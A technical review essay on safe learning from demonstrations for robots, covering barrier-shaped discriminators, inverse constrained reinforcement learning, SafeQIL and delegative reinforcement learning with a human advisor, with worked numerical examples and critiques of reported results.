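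At every step, the planner samples many short action sequences and uses a model of the vehicle to predict where each one leads. It scores each sequence by adding up the AIRL reward along the predicted path, plus a learned estimate of the final state's value. It then combines the sequences into a plan, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores, executes the first action and replans from the new state. Each training iteration collects a batch of episodes this way, then updates the discriminator and then the value estimate. There is no separate policy update, because a change in the reward changes the plans immediately.

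Planning helps the robot recover when it leaves the expert's path. Han and colleagues trained MPAIL and GAIL on four simulated drives that started within a metre of the same point, then placed the cars anywhere in a square 40 metres wide. Far more cars reached the goal with MPAIL, although it planned at most three metres ahead. In another test, a small real car had to follow a path from one recorded drive after training in simulation. Its average distance from the path was 0.56 metres with GAIL's policy, 0.37 with a planner that used GAIL's reward, and 0.17 with MPAIL. The first improvement came from planning with the same reward, and the second from using the planner while learning the reward. These figures cover only the best five laps of each method, so they are weak evidence about each method's worst behaviour.

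A planner can predict a collision without avoiding it. If the discriminator hasn't yet learned to give crates a low score, a sequence that hits one may score as well as any other. MPAIL's vehicle model is also approximate and leaves out wheel slip and suspension. Safety depends most on the score the planner gives each predicted state.

### A discriminator in the form of a barrier

Vishwakarma and colleagues shape that score with a method they call Discriminative Barrier Functions (DBF). They require the discriminator to have the form

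D_h(s,s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

which is the barrier condition with all its terms on one side. D_h is zero or positive if the step satisfies the condition and negative if it doesn't. With κ at 0.1, a robot that stays at h = 1 scores 0.10. It scores 0.05 if it moves to a state with h = 0.95, and −0.05 if it moves to one with h = 0.85.

This form is close to g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), which AIRL uses to separate the goal from the dynamics. DBF drops the discount factor γ and replaces the free function g with α(h), so one network has to represent both where the robot should be and how fast it may approach the boundary.

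Three terms train the network. The first comes from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant of adversarial training that compares average scores instead of probabilities. It raises

E_E[D_h] − E_π[D_h],

the difference between the expert's average score and the learner's. The second is a gradient penalty, (‖∇D_h‖ − 1)², averaged over points between the expert's data and the learner's. It discourages the score from changing too sharply between similar states. The third term acts on h itself, to make it positive on the expert's states and negative on the learner's. In the experiments, the weights on these terms were 1, 10 and 5.

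Vishwakarma and colleagues call the third term a hinge loss, but the formula they print doesn't behave like one. It maximises

E_E[max(δ + h, 0)] + E_π[max(δ − h, 0)].

A hinge loss has zero gradient once h exceeds the margin δ. This formula still has a gradient beyond the margin, and it has none on expert states with h below −δ, which need correcting most. The printed signs may be a mistake that isn't in the code.

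Training otherwise follows the usual adversarial cycle, updating h on the demonstrations and on the learner's past transitions, sampled from a replay buffer. DBF-AIRL and DBF-MPAIL use D_h as the reward, while DBF-GAIL uses the logarithm of the corresponding probability.

### Results in the maze

The main simulation used the maze with moving walls described earlier. The test maze had an extra vertical wall in the middle that the car had never encountered. The results are averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

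| Method | Collisions | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% ± 25.4 | −0.030 ± 0.174 |
| AIRL | 0% | 0.246 ± 0.041 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 0.455 ± 0.029 |
| DBF-GAIL | 0% | 0.300 ± 0.014 |
| DBF-AIRL | 0% | 0.264 ± 0.078 |
| DBF-MPAIL | 0% | 0.338 ± 0.022 |

Neither plain AIRL nor any method with a barrier-shaped discriminator hit a wall. During training, AIRL had a lower cost rate and a higher reward than DBF-AIRL. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that AIRL's reward is already conservative enough in this maze. That is plausible, but it means the barrier is not necessary for a collision-free result.

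With the barrier, MPAIL had no collisions and earned about a quarter less task reward. The barrier may not be the only reason the collisions stopped, because DBF-MPAIL also adds a replay buffer of 200,000 transitions, uses a different loss, and has a discriminator learning rate seven times as high as MPAIL's. Orsini and colleagues found that a large buffer improves adversarial imitation even without a barrier. A fairer comparison would keep all these changes and remove only the restriction on the form of D_h.

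The network's inputs also help explain how it can recognise a wall in a new place without any labels. It receives the car's position and a number indicating whether the map cell directly under the car contains an obstacle. The expert's drives should contain few or no occupied cells, so the discriminator can easily learn to attribute occupied cells to the learner.

But this input changes only when the car reaches the wall. Since the training walls move, position alone gives little warning, so h may stay high until the last step and then drop. DBF-MPAIL can still react in time because its planner looks up the map at each predicted position, 11 steps ahead. The policy networks in DBF-GAIL and DBF-AIRL receive the surrounding map directly. In both cases, the map and the learner's foresight provide much of the early warning that a barrier function should supply.

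The network has no input for speed either. In the braking example, a robot 95 centimetres from a crate is safe at 0.5 m/s and certain to crash at 1 m/s, but this network would have to give both states the same h. This may matter little for a slow model car, which can stop quickly, but it would matter a great deal for a full-sized car.

### Results on a real car

Vishwakarma and colleagues then ran four of the trained learners on a model car, five times in each of four obstacle arrangements. The demonstrations came from a room without obstacles, and the learners trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles.

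| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| MPAIL | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| DBF-GAIL | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| DBF-MPAIL | 13 | 0 | 7 |

This is the best evidence for the method. Of MPAIL and DBF-MPAIL, only MPAIL collided, six times in all. If the two had been equally likely to collide and every trial was independent, MPAIL would have had all six collisions only about 1% of the time. DBF-MPAIL was also the only learner to reach the goal more than once.

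Twenty trials without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. DBF-GAIL's record is less impressive than it looks because it almost never completed the task. It stayed half a metre from the obstacles on average, whereas DBF-MPAIL passed within 19 centimetres. A motion-capture system also gave the car the exact positions of itself and the obstacles, which few robots have outside a laboratory.

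None of these 80 trials involved exploration, because the learners had finished training. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) describes training MPAIL's successor, MPAIL2, on a real robot from the start. This planner learns its own model of how the world responds to its actions. A robot arm learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes and succeeded in 82% of trials at its best checkpoint. It had no reward function, simulator or recorded actions to learn from.

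MPAIL2 has no barrier, and success rates don't show how hard the arm pressed or what it knocked over. But its reward also maximises the difference between the expert's average score and the learner's, with a gradient penalty and a replay buffer. This makes it a good starting point for the missing comparison, in which researchers could train it on a real arm with and without the barrier form and count the damage in each case.

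### Does the barrier make exploration safer?

Vishwakarma and colleagues present DBF as a step towards safe online learning in the real world. The falling cost rate partly supports this, but damage can continue while the rate falls, and DBF-MPAIL's total collisions kept rising throughout training.

The first collisions happen because the network for h, like any untrained discriminator, can't at first distinguish a wall from open floor, and it learns what an occupied cell means mostly from the learner's own collisions. CBFIRL avoids the need for these collisions by generating its dangerous examples in advance.

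Vishwakarma and colleagues compared linear, cubic and exponential choices of α for DBF-MPAIL and found that the linear one reduced the cost rate fastest and led to the fewest collisions. They also report that the discriminator's outputs stayed between −0.5 and 0 during these runs. If those outputs are D_h itself, the learner's steps almost always violated the barrier condition that the network had learned, although the robot was learning to violate it less.

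DBF also labels every expert state safe and every learner state unsafe, which works well while the learner drives badly but causes problems as it improves. Suppose a narrow gap between crates accounts for 10% of the expert's states and 4% of the stored learner states. Training raises h in the gap because the expert's share is larger. Once the learner's share also reaches 10%, the same states carry both labels equally often, and the two halves of the sign term cancel within the margin δ. If the learner's share then rises to 15%, training lowers h and the gap starts to look unsafe, although the gap itself hasn't changed.

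The replay buffer only delays this conflict, by keeping data from the poor early policy in the comparison. A learner that keeps imitating well will eventually fill the buffer with expert-like behaviour, leaving less and less data from which the barrier can learn which states are unsafe.

When the demonstrations cover only some of the safe routes, the same labels also cause the overcaution described earlier. Overcaution might explain some of the seven real trials in which DBF-MPAIL neither collided nor reached the goal, but differences between the simulator and the real car could also be responsible.

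Better labels would help with both problems. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest expanding the safe set with learner data known to be safe, or using the smaller of the designer's barrier and the one the network learns. With the second option, the network could make the robot more cautious than the designer's barrier requires, but never less. They have not tested either suggestion.

### A barrier-shaped reward is not a certified barrier

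A barrier function guarantees safety by ruling out every step that violates its condition. DBF instead turns the condition into a reward, so a learner that maximises total reward can violate the condition at one step if doing so leads to higher rewards later.

With α(h) = κh, the undiscounted total of D_h over an episode is

h(s_T) − h(s_0) + κ·Σ_t h(s_t),

because the differences between successive values cancel. Suppose κ is 0.1, the robot starts at h = 0.5, and the dock has h = 1. One route reaches the dock in 30 steps and stays at h = 0.5 all the way. Another takes ten steps but scrapes a crate for two of them, at h = −0.5. Over 100 steps, including the time spent at the dock, the safe route earns 9.0 and the scraping route 9.8. The robot therefore scrapes the crate, even though h correctly identifies the crate as unsafe and the learner has optimised its reward perfectly.

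A planner could avoid this by rejecting every sequence that contains a negative D_h, but DBF-MPAIL only sums the scores. Rejection would be useless without a valid h. It might also leave no sequences to choose from during training, since most of the learner's steps appear to have negative scores.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much more it takes to certify a barrier learned from demonstrations. The designer has to specify which states are safe, for instance by setting a minimum distance between vehicles. The method also needs a model of the dynamics and a model that estimates the vehicle's state from its sensors, each with a known upper limit on its error. The barrier condition must then hold for every error within those limits.

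The demonstrations must also be dense enough. Suppose h is at least 0.1 at every demonstrated position and can change by at most 1 per metre. Then h must be positive within 10 centimetres of each position, so the positions along a path can be no more than 20 centimetres apart. Lindemann and colleagues derive similar conditions for the whole barrier requirement, and a designer can check them after training. If they hold, the barrier is valid between the data points as well as at them.

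DBF relies on a similar intuition. Its gradient penalty discourages sharp changes in the score, and Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that each expert state has a small safe region around it. But the penalty doesn't guarantee a limit on the slope, and nobody checks the slope, the spacing of the data or the error in the vehicle model after training. Their proof shows that restricting the discriminator to barrier functions gives a well-defined imitation objective, but not that the trained network is a valid barrier for the car.

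Lindemann and colleagues learn their barrier from recordings of safe driving, before any learned controller drives, and test it in a driving simulator with camera images. A barrier certified this way could in principle protect an adversarial learner from its first episode. But the designer would have to supply the safe set and the error limits, which DBF was designed not to require.

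## Inferring unknown constraints from demonstrations

A barrier learned from demonstrations marks places as possibly unsafe because the expert never went there. If the learner also knows the task's reward, it can infer more about why the expert avoided them. An operator who takes a longer route when a shorter one is available gives up reward, which suggests that something on the shorter route is forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from this kind of evidence.

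Adversarial imitation gives the learner neither the reward nor the constraint, whereas inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually gives it the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. If the reward is unknown too, an operator who takes a longer route might be obeying a constraint or might simply prefer that route.

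### What a detour reveals

Suppose the wheeled robot can reach its dock by two routes. The short one uses 6 units of battery charge and crosses a wet floor, and the long one uses 10 and avoids it. The reward is minus the charge used, and nobody has told the robot that the wet floor is forbidden.

Most ICRL methods assume a maximum-entropy expert, who prefers routes with high reward but sometimes takes others. Under a constraint C, the probability of a route τ is

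p(τ | C) = exp(β·r(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Z(C).

Here r(τ) is the route's total reward, and 1_C(τ) is 1 if the route obeys the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. β sets how strongly the expert favours routes with higher reward. Z(C), the sum of exp(β·r(τ)) over all permitted routes, normalises the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The likelihood of several demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

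With β at 1 and no constraint, the operator would take the long route with probability e^(−10)/(e^(−6) + e^(−10)) = 1/(1 + e⁴), about 1.8%. If the wet floor is forbidden, the probability is 1. A single drive along the long route is therefore about 56 times as likely with the constraint as without it. This evidence is weaker when β is lower. At 0.25, an unconstrained operator would take the long route 27% of the time, so one such drive would favour the constraint by less than four to one.

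The demonstrated rewards are fixed, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z smallest while still permitting every demonstration. Such a constraint forbids high-reward routes that the expert never took. Forbidding everything outside the demonstrations would make Z smaller still, so ICRL methods also penalise the size of the forbidden set. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm by Scobee and Sastry that builds this set greedily, one state at a time.

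A penalty in the reward could also explain the detour. If crossing the wet floor cost an extra 4.5 units, the short route would total 10.5 and the robot would go round. If someone then moved the furniture so that the long route used 12 units, this robot would drive across the wet floor, while one that had learned a constraint would still go round. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints and penalties generalise differently. The constraint is safer if the operator would never cross the wet floor, but needlessly strict if he would cross it to save enough charge.

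### A loop that resembles adversarial imitation

In a room with continuous positions and speeds, an algorithm can't list every state. A version by Malik and others, which the survey also describes, trains a neural network φ(s,a) to estimate the probability that an action is permitted in a state. The probability that a whole route is permitted is the product of φ over its steps.

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first trains the policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint, typically with a Lagrange multiplier. It then changes φ to make the demonstrations more likely. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient for that update is

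β · (E_E[Σ_t ∇log φ(s_t,a_t)] − E_π[Σ_t ∇log φ(s_t,a_t)]).

The expert's term raises φ on the expert's steps, and the policy's term lowers it on the policy's steps. The two terms cancel if the policy and the expert visit every state-action pair equally often. A GAIL discriminator learns from the same comparison, but it supplies the policy's whole reward. In ICRL, the task reward stays fixed and φ only rules out state-action pairs.

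Like the barrier-shaped discriminator, ICRL treats everything the policy does as evidence of a violation. Liu and colleagues warn that where the policy's data overlap with the expert's, the updates conflict, which slows training and can mark safe states as forbidden. They describe a remedy by Peng and Billard, which first identifies reliably infeasible policy data and then trains the classifier on those data and the demonstrations.

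The larger problem for safe exploration is that the method learns constraints from data the policy collects by violating them. The first round has no constraint, so a maximum-entropy policy with β at 1 crosses the wet floor in about 98 of 100 episodes, and those crossings lower φ there. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative grid world, the policy's new path in the second round runs through another region that the expert avoided, and the cycle continues until the policy imitates the expert. If a building had five forbidden shortcuts and each round took 100 episodes, the robot could commit nearly 500 violations before it drove like the operator.

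With a simulator, these violations would not happen in the real world. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) note in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ICRL algorithms often assume a model of the dynamics that is known or can be queried at any state and action. Such a model doesn't have to include the harm. The two-route calculation, for example, used only the charge each route needs, and the operator's detour supplied the information about danger. This makes ICRL attractive when someone has an accurate map of a building but no record of its hazards.

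### Hazards that leave no evidence

A third route might use 15 units and pass an open staircase. Once the wet floor is in the forbidden set, the robot's model predicts that the operator will choose the 10-unit route over the 15-unit one 99.3% of the time, even if the staircase is permitted. Twenty drives along the 10-unit route are therefore only about 1.14 times as likely if the staircase is forbidden as if it is permitted. A penalty on the size of the forbidden set easily outweighs that difference, so the algorithm leaves the staircase out of the set.

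More drives in the same building would add little. Liu and colleagues call inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) ill-posed for this reason, and show three forbidden regions that all fit the same demonstrations. Only one explains the expert's detour, and the other two lie where the expert had no reason to go.

The missing constraint does no harm as long as the robot follows the best permitted route in an unchanged building. If a crate blocks the 10-unit route, the route past the staircase becomes the best one left. A partly trained policy can also reach the staircase by chance, and nothing in training lowers φ there until the policy goes there.

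Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) can also infer constraints that don't exist, because it assumes that the expert earns as much reward as the real constraints allow. If an operator takes a detour because he doesn't know that a door was opened last week, ICRL can treat the detour as evidence that the doorway is forbidden. The robot then wastes battery charge by avoiding the doorway, but it doesn't cause any damage.

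### What efficient exploration guarantees

Yue and colleagues study how a learner should explore when it has no model and must travel to each state. Since the demonstrations can't single out one constraint, they try to recover the whole set of minimal cost functions that would make the expert's policy optimal. If an action the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's policy, they class it as breaking the constraint. If it would earn no more, they class it as non-critical, as with the turn towards the staircase.

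The paper proposes two exploration algorithms, BEAR and PCSE. Both maintain an upper bound on the error in each state-action pair's estimated cost, and this bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits. BEAR uses the bound as its reward, so it trains a policy to go where the cost is most uncertain. PCSE does the same but considers only policies that might turn out to be optimal. These policies must have an estimated cost within the budget plus an allowance for error, and an estimated reward close to the best available.

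For BEAR, Yue and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the recovered set is accurate to within ε after a number of samples of order

σ²·S·A / ((1 − γ)²·ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and σ depends on the scale of the rewards and costs, the smallest non-zero advantage, and the discount factor γ. PCSE has the same bound or a lower one. "Efficient" here means that the number grows polynomially, and it can still be enormous. With 100 states, four actions, γ at 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest advantage of 1 and ε at 0.1, the expression comes to about 500 billion.

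These theorems limit how many samples the learner needs, but not how many of those samples violate constraints. BEAR sends the robot where uncertainty is highest, which includes any hazard it has never visited. PCSE avoids policies that it already estimates to be costly, but its allowance starts at 4/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the allowance is 40, while the largest possible discounted cost is 10 if each step costs at most 1, so the cost condition excludes nothing at first. The reward condition steers the robot towards high-reward areas, because undiscovered constraints are likely to be there. In the two-route example, it would favour the wet floor.

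Both algorithms also receive the expert's choice of action in every state the robot visits. An operator would have to advise a robot already on the wet floor, and a fixed log of demonstrations cannot provide that advice.

Yue and colleagues tested six exploration strategies in four small grid worlds, where the environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. Of the six, PCSE needed the fewest samples. In two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because the missing constraints didn't affect the expert's best route. The experiments measured cost only to evaluate the learned policy, so the results don't show how often the agent broke constraints while exploring.

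### Choosing a level of confidence

With only a few demonstrations, a learner can easily infer a constraint that is too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose how confident to be that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. It interprets φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge a route τ safe, and models uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution.

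The distribution works like a tally of votes for and against the route. After four votes for and none against, the average estimate of φ is 0.83, and there is a 90% chance that φ is at least 0.63. After 99 votes for and none against, the figures are 0.99 and 0.98. Earlier methods that learned a distribution used the average. The confidence-aware method uses the lower figure in the likelihood, so a route needs more support before the robot may take it. In practice, a neural network produces the votes by comparing the route with each demonstration, so the accuracy of the stated confidence depends on how well the network is calibrated.

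The same calculation can show whether the designer has enough demonstrations. A small set leads to a strict constraint and a policy with low reward. If the reward is lower than the designer needs, collecting more demonstrations should loosen the constraint at the same level of confidence.

Unusually, Subramanian and colleagues report violations during training as well as afterwards. They used five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, and repeated each experiment 50 times. With confidence set to 70%, the share of training episodes with a violation fell below 30% for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every ICRL method struggled. Other methods, including a version of GAIL with large penalties for violations, began with poor constraints and violated the true ones many times before learning better ones. On one walking task, raising the confidence from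 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

This is direct evidence that a stricter initial constraint makes learning safer, although the remaining violation rate is high for a physical robot. At 30%, 300 of every 1,000 episodes would include a violation. The confidence level also applies to the inferred constraint, not to each episode. Suppose ten robots each use a different inferred constraint, and three of those constraints are too loose. Seven robots might never violate the true constraint while the other three violate it in every episode. The average rate would be 30%, but a designer with one robot would see violations in either none of its episodes or all of them.

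### Staying close to the demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, do without a constraint model. Their algorithm, SCOPIL, trains a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) to maximise the known reward, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. The condition is

E_D[−log π(a|s) − α·H(π(·|s))] ≤ δ,

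where the average is over the demonstrated pairs, H is the policy's entropy in each state, α is its weight and δ is the permitted distance. The term −log π(a|s) is the logarithmic cloning loss described earlier.

SCOPIL therefore combines reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, and has neither a discriminator nor a cost function. At the fork in the two-route example, the condition encourages the robot to turn the way the operator did. But the condition applies only to states in the log. If the robot takes the short route by mistake, the condition does not discourage it from driving onto the wet floor, and the reward encourages it to keep going.

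In experiments with SCOPIL, an agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing certain lines and circles. Each setting had demonstrations from 40 games. With one line and one circle, SCOPIL agents broke a constraint 0.09 times per game, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for SAC, which ignores the constraints. ICRL had trained for eight times as many steps as SCOPIL. SCOPIL's average reward was somewhat lower, at −13.5 versus −11.9 for ICRL and −11.3 for SAC. With nine constraints, SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game.

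All the test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so these results are limited evidence of what happens elsewhere on the board. Violations fell faster during training than with the other two methods. Still, Papadopoulos and Vouros leave enforcing hard constraints during learning to later work.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

The same researchers address situations outside the log in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). They object to multiplying φ over a whole route, as ICRL does. If φ is 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the product is 0.37, and a single unfamiliar step can keep the product low for the rest of the route. A robot that has strayed then has little to gain by returning to safety.

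Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each state separately. A discriminator φ(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations, and each step counts as

φ(s)·r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s))·log φ(s).

Suppose every step has a task reward of 1. A step is then worth 0.89 in a familiar state where φ is 0.9, but −1.97 in an unfamiliar state where φ is 0.1, so the robot gains by returning to familiar states.

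SafeQIL also limits the value of unfamiliar states by lowering the value of any action there that the critic rates above the closest demonstrated step. This makes the robot less likely to follow an unfamiliar route to reach a large reward at its end. Pessimistic critics from offline reinforcement learning lower the values of untried actions, whereas SafeQIL limits the value of every action in an unfamiliar state. The algorithm finds the closest demonstrated step by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors of measurements and ignores their magnitudes. The printed formula selects the step with the lowest similarity, which is presumably a mistake.

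The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. PointCircle2 has boundaries that the robot must not cross, PointGoal1 requires it to navigate among obstacles, and the two car tasks involve pressing buttons and pushing an object. A person provided 40 demonstrations of each task by keyboard, none of which incurred a safety cost. In the table, VICRL is a version of ICRL that learns a distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL trains SAC on a GAIL discriminator's reward. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost per episode, averaged over three training runs for the learned policies.

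| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 7.2, 44.8 | 27.5, 49.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29.3 | 26.3, 5.5 | 11.9, 34.0 | 58.8, 392.2 |
| CarButton1 | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70.1 | −14.1, 34.7 | 0.1, 98.2 | 19.5, 299.3 |
| CarPush2 | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57.2 | −9.1, 55.8 | 0.8, 88.0 | 1.5, 245.4 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros found that SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC and SAC-GAIL on every task. It also had a lower average cost than the original ICRL in both configurations they tried. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although they conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with methods that infer constraints. On the car tasks, VICRL's lower costs came with very poor rewards. SafeQIL's rewards on those tasks were also negative, so its lower costs there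 partly reflect a failure to do the task.

The advantage over SAC-GAIL is also uncertain. On CarButton1, the standard deviations of the two costs were 73 and 82, larger than the difference between the averages. The human set a higher standard, incurring no cost and earning more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. Safer and better policies therefore existed, but the learners failed to find them even though they had access to the reward.

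On PointGoal1, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing its updates on demonstrated steps instead lowered the cost to 8, but the reward fell to −3.7 because the agent became too cautious to do the task.

More demonstrations didn't reliably help. On CarPush2, SafeQIL's cost was 57 with 40 demonstrations, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting actions for similar states. Subramanian and colleagues found that more demonstrations improved the reward on the walking task, but their demonstrations came from a single trained policy. A designer who collects human demonstrations until the policy earns enough reward may therefore have to keep collecting for longer than Subramanian and colleagues' results suggest.

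The costs in the table come from 40 test episodes after training, so they don't include anything the robot hit during its million training steps. If the robot had been as safe throughout training as it was at the end, 1,000 training episodes on PointGoal1 would have accumulated a total cost of about 34,000. The early episodes were probably worse, because SafeQIL's discriminator starts out untrained and no safety layer blocks dangerous actions during training.

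## Asking an overseer before acting

SafeQIL and the other constraint-learning methods leave the robot to act alone in places about which the demonstrations provide no information. For some hazards, no learning rule can make that safe. Suppose the robot reaches a landing with two closed doors, one leading to a charging dock and the other to an open lift shaft. The operator has never used either door, so the demonstrations would be the same whether the shaft was on the left or the right.

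The two buildings look identical from the landing, the robot's log is the same in both, and the robot can find out what is behind a door only by going through it. Any rule for choosing a door must therefore give the same probabilities in both buildings. If the robot goes left with probability p, it falls with probability p in one building and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it falls with probability 0.5 or more. The shaft is a trap, meaning that nothing the robot does after the fall can make up for it.

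Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, states the argument in terms of regret, the gap between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the learner earns. The example uses two environments. In the first, action a earns 1 per step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of these environments. Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this result by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment restarts. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well across a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to try everything.

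Demonstrations help only at the doors the operator used. Twenty drives through the left door would show which building the robot is in, but twenty drives along another corridor would not, because they would look the same in both buildings. A warning sign on one door would help only if the robot could already interpret such signs.

That leaves three options. The robot can refuse to choose, but then it never falls or charges. A designer can supply prior knowledge, such as the map and vehicle model that FAGIL's safety layer needs. Or the robot can ask someone who knows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the two-door situation the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They argue that asking for help naturally complements the usual assumptions, because a person often supervises high-stakes systems anyway.

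### Handing the decision to an advisor

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the learner one extra action, which hands the current decision to an advisor. The advisor acts, and the learner sees the action and what follows. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward, so the learner has to learn both what the task is and which actions are traps.

The advisor need not be perfect. Let L(a) be the share of all future value that the learner would lose by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The advisor's probability α(a) of choosing that action must satisfy

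α(a) ≤ exp(−β·L(a)) · max_b α(b),

where β measures how rational the advisor is. Rewards n steps ahead count with weight e^(−n/t), so t is roughly the planning horizon. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3).

The condition almost rules out traps but allows frequent small mistakes. Kosoy illustrates it with three actions. One is a trap that ends all future reward, one wastes a single step, and one earns a reward of 1. Suppose t is a million and β is 100,000. The trap loses all future value, so the advisor chooses it with probability at most e^(−100,000). The wasteful action loses only about a millionth of the value, so the advisor may choose it up to e^(−0.1), or 0.90, times as often as the good one, which is up to about 47.5% of the time.

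A learner that always delegated would never fall into the trap in practice, but it would earn only about half of the possible reward. Kosoy's algorithm does better by learning from what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward and how the advisor would act. After each observation, it updates the probability of each hypothesis and discards those below t^(−1/3). It then calculates the expected loss from each action and takes the action with the smallest loss if that loss is below t^(−1/3)/β. Otherwise, it delegates.

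In the example, the learner has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles to the three actions. The limit on expected loss is one ten-millionth, and each wasted step adds one millionth to the loss. The learner therefore delegates, about 350 times on average, until it is 90% sure which action is the good one, and then acts alone.

The proof adds up the losses from steps where the learner acts alone and steps where it delegates to the advisor. When the learner acts alone, it loses at most t^(−1/3)/β per step in expectation, or about t^(2/3)/β over the horizon. Each time it delegates, it loses an amount of order 1/β to the advisor's mistakes, so the proof has to bound the number of delegations.

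The learner delegates only when the loss from every action looks too high, which means that the surviving hypotheses disagree about what is good. A rational advisor would then behave differently under different hypotheses, so the learner gains information by watching the advisor. Each delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty by an amount of order t^(−2/3) on average. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, it delegates at most about t^(2/3) times, and the loss from delegating is again of order t^(2/3)/β. The learner also has a small chance, at most of order t^(−1/3), of discarding the true hypothesis.

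As t grows, all of these losses shrink to zero as a share of the total value. If β grows in proportion to t, the regret is of order t^(2/3) steps' worth of reward. But the constants are large. In the three-action example, the general limit on delegations is about 3.2 million, more than the whole horizon. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in the long run, but it gives no useful estimate of how often this learner will ask.

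### A weaker advisor and a visible reward

A follow-up post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), lets the learner see the reward and requires less of the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is close to optimal in the long run. The rest of the time, it may take harmless but useless actions. In a room without traps, even an advisor that acted at random would qualify if ε were small enough. The 2019 paper uses much the same condition.

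The algorithm in the 2019 paper works in short intervals. At the start of each interval, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and then follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under any one of them, the learner lets the advisor act instead. An action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among those still considered possible, because the advisor never enters a trap.

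This solves the two-door problem with one question. The advisor never goes to the side with the shaft, but the robot doesn't know which side that is. Neither door passes the check, so the robot delegates. The advisor goes left, which rules out a shaft on the left, and the robot can use the left door by itself from then on.

Learning is slower under the weaker assumption, with regret growing as t^(3/4) instead of t^(2/3). Leaving out the constants, regret over 100 million steps is about 1% of the total reward instead of 0.2%. A robot that makes twenty decisions a second would take 58 days to complete that many steps. The constants again matter a great deal. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε at 0.1, the 2019 bound for the same number of steps is at least 0.75 times an unspecified constant, on a scale where 1 means losing all the reward.

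The proofs also assume a finite number of states, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

### Objections to the advisor

Readers of the 2017 posts questioned what the guarantee means. One pointed out that an advisor of the first kind has a small but positive probability of choosing a trap. A learner that relies on such an advisor can enter the trap too, and any fixed probability of doing so makes regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that the probability isn't fixed, because both the advisor and the learner depend on the horizon t. As t grows, the advisor becomes careful enough that the probability of entering a trap shrinks to zero.

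The reply is correct, but people don't become more careful without limit. Suppose an operator makes a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 decisions, however much is at stake. A robot that delegates 10,000 decisions then has a 63% chance of at least one fatal mistake. This is still much safer than having the operator control every step of a million-step run, which would lead to about 100 fatal mistakes if the robot could survive them. The later work assumes a weaker advisor, but that doesn't help here, because the advisor's probability of entering a trap must be exactly zero.

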